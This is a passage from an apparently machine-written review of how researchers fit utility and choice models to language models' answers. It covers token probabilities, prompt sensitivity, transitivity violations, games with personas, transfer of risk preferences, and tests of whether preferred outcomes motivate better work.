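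However, the usual standard errors are wrong for beliefs, because the standard formula treats each probability as if it were one random choice. With one run per price, the printed standard error of the price coefficient was 0.264, but the standard deviation of the estimates across repeated samples was only 0.046. Resampling whole runs gives a better measure of this uncertainty.

Fitting the open and commercial models in the portfolio study with the same log-likelihood would make them easier to compare. GPT-4o could even have been included in the score regressions, because the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities at temperature 1 equals the difference between their scores. Sun and Zhang obtained token probabilities from a slightly later version of GPT-4o, although Buchanan and Foster state that OpenAI's interface doesn't provide them.

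Asking a model to state its choice probabilities is no substitute for reading them from token scores. When Sun and Zhang asked GPT-4o for its probability of buying Pampers, it answered between 42% and 49% at every price, even though it almost always chose Pampers when they were cheaper than Huggies.

### What the scores leave undetermined

Token scores remove sampling noise but don't identify the right utility formula. In the nappy study, the fitted curve missed the actual shares at three held-out prices by about 6 percentage points, and using 1,000 runs instead of one left the belief-based error almost unchanged. The share buying Pampers rises at 35 and 40 cents, perhaps because these are round numbers, and a formula linear in price can't reproduce those rises.

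The portfolio formula implies that the utility of an actual return x is x − a × x², which peaks at 1/(2a). For Ministral, the peak is at 44%, so a return of 60% would be worse than one of 44%. This is an implausible description of an investor, even if the formula fits choices between summary statistics quite well. Exact scores are still a good basis for comparing formulas, because they have no sampling noise to hide the formulas' errors.

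Even with exact scores, the estimates depend on the prompt's wording. Ministral has the highest risk aversion in the table, but its estimate falls from 0.0114 to 0.0043 under each of the two other wordings Buchanan and Foster tried. The fourfold range across models therefore depends partly on one model's estimate under one wording.

The required answer format can matter as much. Sun and Zhang found that GPT-4o's demand for Pampers responded more sharply to price when they required a one-word answer. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities often misrepresent what instruction-tuned models go on to write. Ending the prompt with "I choose Option" reduces this problem. Most of the open models then put over 99% of the probability on the labels, though Llama 3.1 70B still puts about a quarter elsewhere. Even a model that always names a label might answer differently if it started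 its own sentence.

We also can't tell from exact token scores why sensitivity differs. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) found that when Gemma 4 31B begins an answer to a mathematics problem, the version trained to follow instructions gives its most likely first token a probability of 0.995, while the version without that training spreads its probability more widely. The high sensitivity, s, in the portfolio task may likewise come partly from training that concentrates the model's probabilities in general, rather than from a stronger preference for higher returns.

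The method is least suited to models that reason before answering. By the time such a model writes "A", its reasoning has usually settled the choice, so the probability of "A" is close to 0 or 1 and is no more informative than the choice itself. The uncertainty lies in which line of reasoning the model follows, and measuring it requires many complete answers. Token probabilities may also be unavailable for these models. Users in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quote an error message stating that token probabilities are not supported with reasoning models, although one user could still get some from GPT-5.1.

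Buchanan and Foster asked four of the open models to explain their reasoning before choosing. Estimated risk aversion fell by over 40% for Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral and rose by about a quarter for Gemma 2 and Qwen3 8B. Sensitivity increased for all four, but so did position bias, even when we divide it by s. For Llama, the bias grew from the equivalent of 4.5 percentage points of return to 14.4. But *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced position bias in almost all the models it tested. It used multiple-choice questions with correct answers, where reasoning can lead to the same answer whatever the order of the options. A choice between a safer and a riskier portfolio has no correct answer, so the model may find arguments for whichever option it considers first.

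## Tests of whether fitted preferences predict other choices

A fitted parameter is useful mainly if it predicts choices that were not used to fit it. The easiest test is *held-out prediction*, in which the researcher fits the choice model to some menus and checks its predictions on the rest. It is harder to predict answers to a different task that involves the same preference, such as a sharing game instead of a choice between fixed payments. It is harder still to show that an outcome a language model consistently chooses also works as an incentive, so that the model does better work when the outcome depends on it. Language models usually do well on held-out menus, less consistently on other tasks, and so far poorly on incentives. People's risk preferences also carry over only partly between tasks.

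### New menus of the same kind

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted 28 utility scales, one for each of seven language models in each of four domains: animal species, religions, countries and political policies. Each menu offered two outcomes, such as saving 60 giant pandas or saving one human. They used Thurstone's model with a separate utility for every outcome, and held out 5% of the possible pairs. The fits predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices on average, and 88.9% in the worst of the 28 cases.

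Some of these predictions were easy. In three domains the outcomes state how many lives are saved, and within any one religion, species or country the fitted utilities rise almost perfectly with that number. A fit that captured little else would still correctly predict the choice between saving 1,000 lives and saving one. Policies have no such numbers, yet average accuracy there was 92.1%. More fundamentally, every outcome in a held-out pair also appeared in other pairs used for fitting. Each domain has 136 to 168 separate utilities and no formula linking them to the outcomes' features, so these fits, unlike a portfolio formula, can't predict anything about a new outcome.

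Accuracy also only tests whether the fit identifies the more likely answer. Predicting how often a language model gives each answer is harder, and a single utility scale can fail badly at it. Suppose a model ranks three items A, B, C in 60% of its answers and B, C, A in the other 40%. It picks A over B 60% of the time, B over C every time, and A over C 60% of the time. No single scale reproduces these rates under the logit rule. If B's utility is far enough above C's that the model picks B every time, and A's is slightly above B's, then the rule predicts that the model will also pick A over C every time.

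Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for violations of transitivity in seven open-weight models. They asked about all pairs of 50 items in four tasks: which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice, which joke is funnier, which American city is larger, and which isotope has the longer half-life. The first task uses dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a large online survey about self-driving cars. In that task, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. In nearly every combination of model and task, the violations were larger than a single scale with independent errors could plausibly produce. They persisted with the wording and option order fixed.

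### A mixture of rankings

Chawla and colleagues' alternative is a mixture of Bradley–Terry models. A Bradley–Terry model is the logit rule with a separate utility for each item. The mixture has up to five sets of utilities, and for each question the chooser draws one set at random according to the sets' weights. With some probability the chooser then answers by coin flip, as in the lapse model, and otherwise it follows the logit rule. The table gives the effective number of rankings, which is 1 if one set has all the weight and 5 if all five have equal weight.

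| Group | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64 | 2.99 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49 | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81 | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
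| People | 2.57 | – | – | – |

Chawla and colleagues divided the pairs into five groups, held out each group in turn, and compared how well the mixture and an ordinary Bradley–Terry model predicted the held-out frequencies. The mixture did as well or better in most cases, with the largest gains on half-lives and moral dilemmas. They attribute the small or absent gains on jokes and cities to fits with close to one ranking, but their own counts of rankings are well above 1 for five of the seven models on jokes and four of the seven on cities. Additional rankings that barely improve prediction may only describe the data used to fit them.

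The mixture also doesn't explain every violation of the single-scale prediction. Gemma 4 31B violates the prediction on moral dilemmas, yet the best mixture gives it only one ranking. The same is true of seven other combinations in the table, so something besides multiple rankings must produce the violations there. The researchers acknowledge that errors correlated across comparisons could look like multiple rankings. Such errors are plausible, since two similar people may be easier to compare than two who differ in age, profession and sex.

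In simulations, the fitting procedure failed to recover the true parameters when there were many very similar rankings, because similar rankings imply the same answer on most pairs. It also failed when coin flips dominated the choices and left little information about any ranking. Even with dissimilar rankings, recovery was somewhat worse with five rankings than with three or fewer. Four fits in the table have an effective number above 4, so we shouldn't interpret their individual rankings. Four other fits failed the researchers' convergence checks.

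Where the mixture does help, the rankings may not represent competing values. DeepSeek-R1's rankings are inconsistent about a fact, the size of Denver. Two of them, with a combined weight of 41%, place it third among the 50 cities, while the most heavily weighted one places it 41st. In the human mixture, the largest ranking (59%) favors sparing children and pregnant women, and the second largest (26%) favors sparing doctors and executives. These answers come from many people, so the rankings probably reflect disagreement among them.

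### Separating preferences from mistakes

Games are a harder test of a fitted preference because a player's choice also depends on how far ahead they look. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) estimate preferences and decision errors together. Three language models (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B) each played against a scripted partner, and the prompt stated the partner's rule. Each game lasted one to five rounds. In each round, both players received 10 tokens and chose a number from 0 to 10.

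- In the *public goods game*, the number is a contribution that returns less than it costs to the giver but also benefits the partner.
- In the *collective-risk dilemma*, both players risk losing part of what they kept if their joint contribution falls short of a threshold.
- In the *common-pool dilemma*, the number is effort spent on harvesting a shared stock, which collapses if the players take too much.

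Choices in all three games also change an environmental outcome, which the prompt reports separately from earnings. The utility formula is

utility = money weight × [(1 − altruism) × own payoff + altruism × partner's payoff] − equality weight × payoff gap + environment weight × environmental outcome

The absolute values of the three weights must add up to 1, so that the weights can be estimated separately from the sensitivity s. Five other parameters describe how the player decides: s (β in the paper), a discount on future rounds, the probability of considering only the current round, a tendency to repeat the last action, and a lapse rate.

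A two-round public goods game shows why these additions matter. Suppose each contributed token returns 0.6 tokens to the giver and 0.9 to the partner, and the partner copies the player's previous contribution. A player who contributes a token in the first round loses 0.4 tokens in that round but gains 0.9 in the second, so a completely selfish player who looks ahead will contribute. A choice model that assumes players consider only the current round can explain this contribution only by altruism, with an altruism parameter of at least 0.4/1.3 = 0.31. Conversely, if a selfish player contributes nothing because they don't look ahead, a model that assumes perfect foresight can't explain the choice by selfishness. It must treat the choice as noise or attribute it to another motive, such as concern for the environment in a version where contributions cause harm.

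Including the additional parameters prevents such errors, but different parameter values can then explain the same choice. A selfish player might contribute nothing in the first round because they ignore the second round, discount it by more than 56%, or chose carelessly. The design helps to separate these explanations. In the last round there is nothing to look ahead to, so a player who still contributes in our example must care about the partner or have another reason to give. Repeating scenarios also helps, because a player who looks ahead only half the time will contribute in about half the repetitions, whereas a consistent player who discounts heavily never will. Abels and colleagues ran 500 scenarios per game and repeated 100 of them ten times.

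Abels and colleagues also used priors that favour careful play, with little discounting, few lapses and a high s. When a strange preference and a mistake explain the data about equally well, these priors push the estimate towards the strange preference. The preference weights may therefore still include some errors, and Abels and colleagues accept that joint estimation doesn't guarantee a unique separation of preferences from errors.

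In held-out scenarios, the joint model predicted better than a model with fitted preferences but nearly perfect play. This comparison slightly favors the joint model, because a near-deterministic model incurs a large penalty whenever the player does anything unexpected. A stricter test would use a model with fitted preferences and an ordinary free s, but no discounting, short-sightedness, repetition or lapses. The main comparison doesn't include that model among its four alternatives, so the results don't show how much these four mechanisms add to the standard logit.

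### Personas with known preferences

Abels and colleagues also checked their estimates against preferences they had assigned. They wrote prompts for 24 personas, including one that cares equally about its own income and the environment. The comparison covered 23 of them, because one persona cares about nothing and has no assigned weights. Across the personas, the correlation between assigned and estimated weights was 0.92 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.89 in the public goods game, 0.87 in the common-pool dilemma and 0.83 in a separate battery of 15 preference tests.

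These correlations pool all the weights and depend heavily on extreme personas. Intermediate personas were much harder to tell apart: when the assigned money weight was 1/3 or 1/2, the average estimates in the games were 0.47 and 0.48. A persona that cares only about the environment had an estimated environment weight of 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.88 in the public goods game and 0.42 in the common-pool dilemma. In the common-pool dilemma, preserving the common stock is often profitable as well as good for the environment, so choices may not distinguish the two motives well.

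The model predicted held-out choices better when the preference weights could differ from the values assigned in the instructions than when they were fixed at those values, even when the researchers refitted all the decision parameters in both versions. The differences are therefore at least partly systematic within a game, although they could come from a wrong utility formula or from a different preference.

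### From preference tests to games, and from game to game

The 15 tests consist of one-off choices that involve no strategy. Most come from studies of people, and they include splitting money with a passive recipient and paying to retire European emission permits. Without a persona, all three language models put about equal weight on their own money and the recipient's, and a high weight on the environment. In the games, their altruism was close to zero and their environment weights were much lower.

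Abels and colleagues then used the battery estimates to predict choices in the last round of each game, where planning and discounting no longer matter, so poor planning can't explain any prediction errors. In all nine combinations of model and game, the language model earned more for itself than the estimates predicted. The gap was widest for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game, where the estimates implied a fairly even division but the models kept most of the money.

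The differences between choices in the battery and in the games could reflect a real change in what was at stake. In the battery, the recipient depends on the chooser's generosity, and the environmental money goes to a charity or to permits. In the games, the partner has an income and follows a printed rule, and the environmental outcome is a number of experimental units. People might reasonably be less generous in the games too, but no people played them, so this can't be checked. Abels and colleagues note that the tests are trusted for people because scores predict behaviour with real money at stake, but that evidence comes from other settings.

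Transfer from one game to another looks better. The researchers used all the parameters estimated in one game to predict choices in each of the others, without refitting. The benchmark was a perfect planner with the persona's assigned preferences. The transferred parameters predicted the most likely action at least as accurately as the benchmark in 15 of 18 comparisons. The exceptions were Qwen's two transfers to the common-pool dilemma and Muse's transfer from that game to the public goods game. Parameters from the collective-risk dilemma best predicted choices in the other two games, perhaps because that dilemma shares features with each.

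The successful predictions between games support a stable disposition less strongly than the battery's failed predictions count against one. The scores for transfer between games average over the 23 personas, and both games' prompts contained the same persona instructions. These scores therefore show that a language model applies an instruction similarly in two games, whereas the battery's failed predictions concern models without any instruction. A fairer comparison is between estimates within the persona conditions. For the money and environment weights, another game's estimates usually correlated more strongly with the target game's than the battery's did. For equality, the battery did nearly as well as another game, and for altruism, the differences were small for two of the three models.

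### How far human risk preferences carry over

Most of the parameters in the earlier sections concern risk, where there is more human evidence. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* of three measures of uncertainty preference gives the usual standards, which are that two measures of the same thing should correlate at 0.5 or more, and that a measure repeated after a week or two should correlate with itself at about 0.8. Measures of risk preference often fall short of these standards. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 respondents. Stability over time varied considerably with age, with the domain (such as investment or drinking), and between self-reports and behavioural tasks.

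People have something like a general attitude to risk. *Stability of Risk Preferences During COVID-19* summarises a study by Frey and colleagues that gave people 39 measures of risk preference. A general factor accounted for half of the variance, and factors specific to domains such as health or finance accounted for the rest. But what people said about their willingness to take risks differed substantially from what they did in behavioural tasks. Researchers estimate rho from choices between gambles, which are behavioural tasks.

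Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026) compare people and language models most directly, in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*. They gave 54 language models two surveys about taking risks, two sets of lotteries, and real dilemmas such as whether to retrain for a new career. Another language model compared the advice given on each dilemma and judged which was riskier. Of the 547 human participants, 254 described dilemmas of their own and chose between advice from a relatively cautious model and a relatively bold one. The other 293 wrote advice for other people's dilemmas.

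A language model's survey scores predicted how risky its advice was, and people's survey scores predicted which advice they preferred. Lottery choices predicted neither. Measures that were predictive in people were even more predictive in language models. By this standard, a language model whose lottery choices don't predict its advice is therefore no less coherent than people are.

Two features of the design may exaggerate the contrast between surveys and lotteries. Some survey items, such as moving to a city far from one's family and disagreeing with an authority figure, resemble the dilemmas in content. Each person also faced only three lists of lottery choices, with a top prize of $10, so the lottery scores probably contain a lot of noise. Noise is less of a problem for the language models, which answered each question at least ten times. But if most models roughly maximize expected value,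 as the reasoning models in Ge and colleagues' study did, their lottery scores may differ too little to predict anything.

*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) takes a simpler approach and compares how six models rank by risk attitude in three tasks. Agreement between the rankings would be good evidence for a general disposition, but it is hard to establish with only six models. Two rankings must agree on at least 14 of the 15 possible pairs of models for the agreement to be significant at the 5% level in a standard two-sided test.

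### Preferred outcomes as incentives

If fitted utilities measured something like desires, a language model should try harder when a preferred outcome is at stake. Zhou and Ackerman tested this with the seven models whose held-out choices they had predicted well. Each model wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's text won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's fitted utilities in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three judge models compared the two texts without seeing the promise.

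| Difference between the two prompts | Share of decided comparisons won by the first | 95% interval | Clear effects among 28 combinations of model and task |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-utility or low-utility outcome | 51.2% | 48.7 to 53.6 | 0 |
| High-utility outcome or funding for a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7 to 51.4 | 1 |
| Plea for maximum effort or no plea | 76.8% | 71.8 to 81.8 | 25 |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1 to 65.7 | 10 |
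| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7 to 45.3 | – |

The preferred outcomes made no detectable difference. The plea for effort rules out two explanations for this, that the judges couldn't recognise better work and that the models were already doing their best. Zhou and Ackerman also found no detectable increase in the effect with wider gaps in utility. Each additional unit multiplied the odds of winning by 1.03, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.14. Letting the models reason before writing essays didn't change the result either.

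The zero in the last column is less informative than the overall average. The judges reached a decision in only 3,865 of the 8,400 comparisons, or about 138 per combination of model and task. After correcting for testing 28 combinations, each would need a win rate above 63% to count as a clear effect. These tests could therefore easily miss a modest incentive effect in one or two models, but an average effect of more than about four percentage points is unlikely.

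A chooser who cared about the outcomes might also have tried equally hard for all of them, because in three of the four domains even the low-utility outcome saves a life, and one could try as hard to save one person as a thousand. That would not explain why the models wrote no better with high-utility outcomes at stake than when the competition had no stated outcome. The sponsor is also fictional, and a model that treats the promise as fiction has no reason to respond to it. That can't be the whole explanation, because harmful outcomes in the same kind of prompt did make the texts worse. Zhou and Ackerman chose the harmful outcomes because training had probably taught models to avoid them, so the worse texts may reflect a learned reluctance to help with harm rather than the outcomes' position on the fitted scale.

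Preferences may affect other behaviour more than they affect essay quality. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models' persistence in a task that ends with a donation depends on who receives the donation. A preference may show more easily in giving up early than in writing a slightly worse essay. Zhou and Ackerman's conclusion that elicited preferences don't act as incentives is therefore well supported for the quality of short texts, but much less so for whether a model accepts or finishes a task. They also tested no people, so there is no human benchmark for how much a stranger's promise of this kind improves an essay.

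### Summary of a task or stable disposition

A fitted parameter may only summarize how a group answers one kind of menu. If so, we should expect 94% accuracy on held-out pairs, but we have no reason to expect the battery to predict behaviour in games. Alternatively, the parameter may estimate a stable disposition that produces the answers in one task and should also influence choices elsewhere.

For language models without a persona, most of the evidence suggests that each measurement describes only its own task. Altruism fell from about half to nearly zero when the task changed from splitting money to playing a game, and utilities that predicted choices did not predict effort. Some estimates, such as Ministral's risk aversion, also changed with the prompt's wording. However, a model's answers to risk surveys do predict the tone of its advice, so some dispositions seem to extend across tasks,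 though the menus that are easiest to fit may not measure them.

Poor transfer from lotteries is not enough to reject the second reading, because people's parameters also transfer poorly, and the same argument would imply that people have no risk preferences. A parameter can also fail to transfer because the utility formula leaves out something that differs between the tasks, such as whether the other player has an income. In that case, the disposition may still be stable.

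If people have a higher lambda than a language model on one set of gambles, they may also be more reluctant to risk losses in another setting. A researcher can test this by giving both groups both tasks and checking whether the fitted gap in the first predicts the size and direction of the gap in the second. A gap that holds across several tasks and wordings would be good evidence of a difference in preference, even if both groups' lambdas changed from one task to the next.
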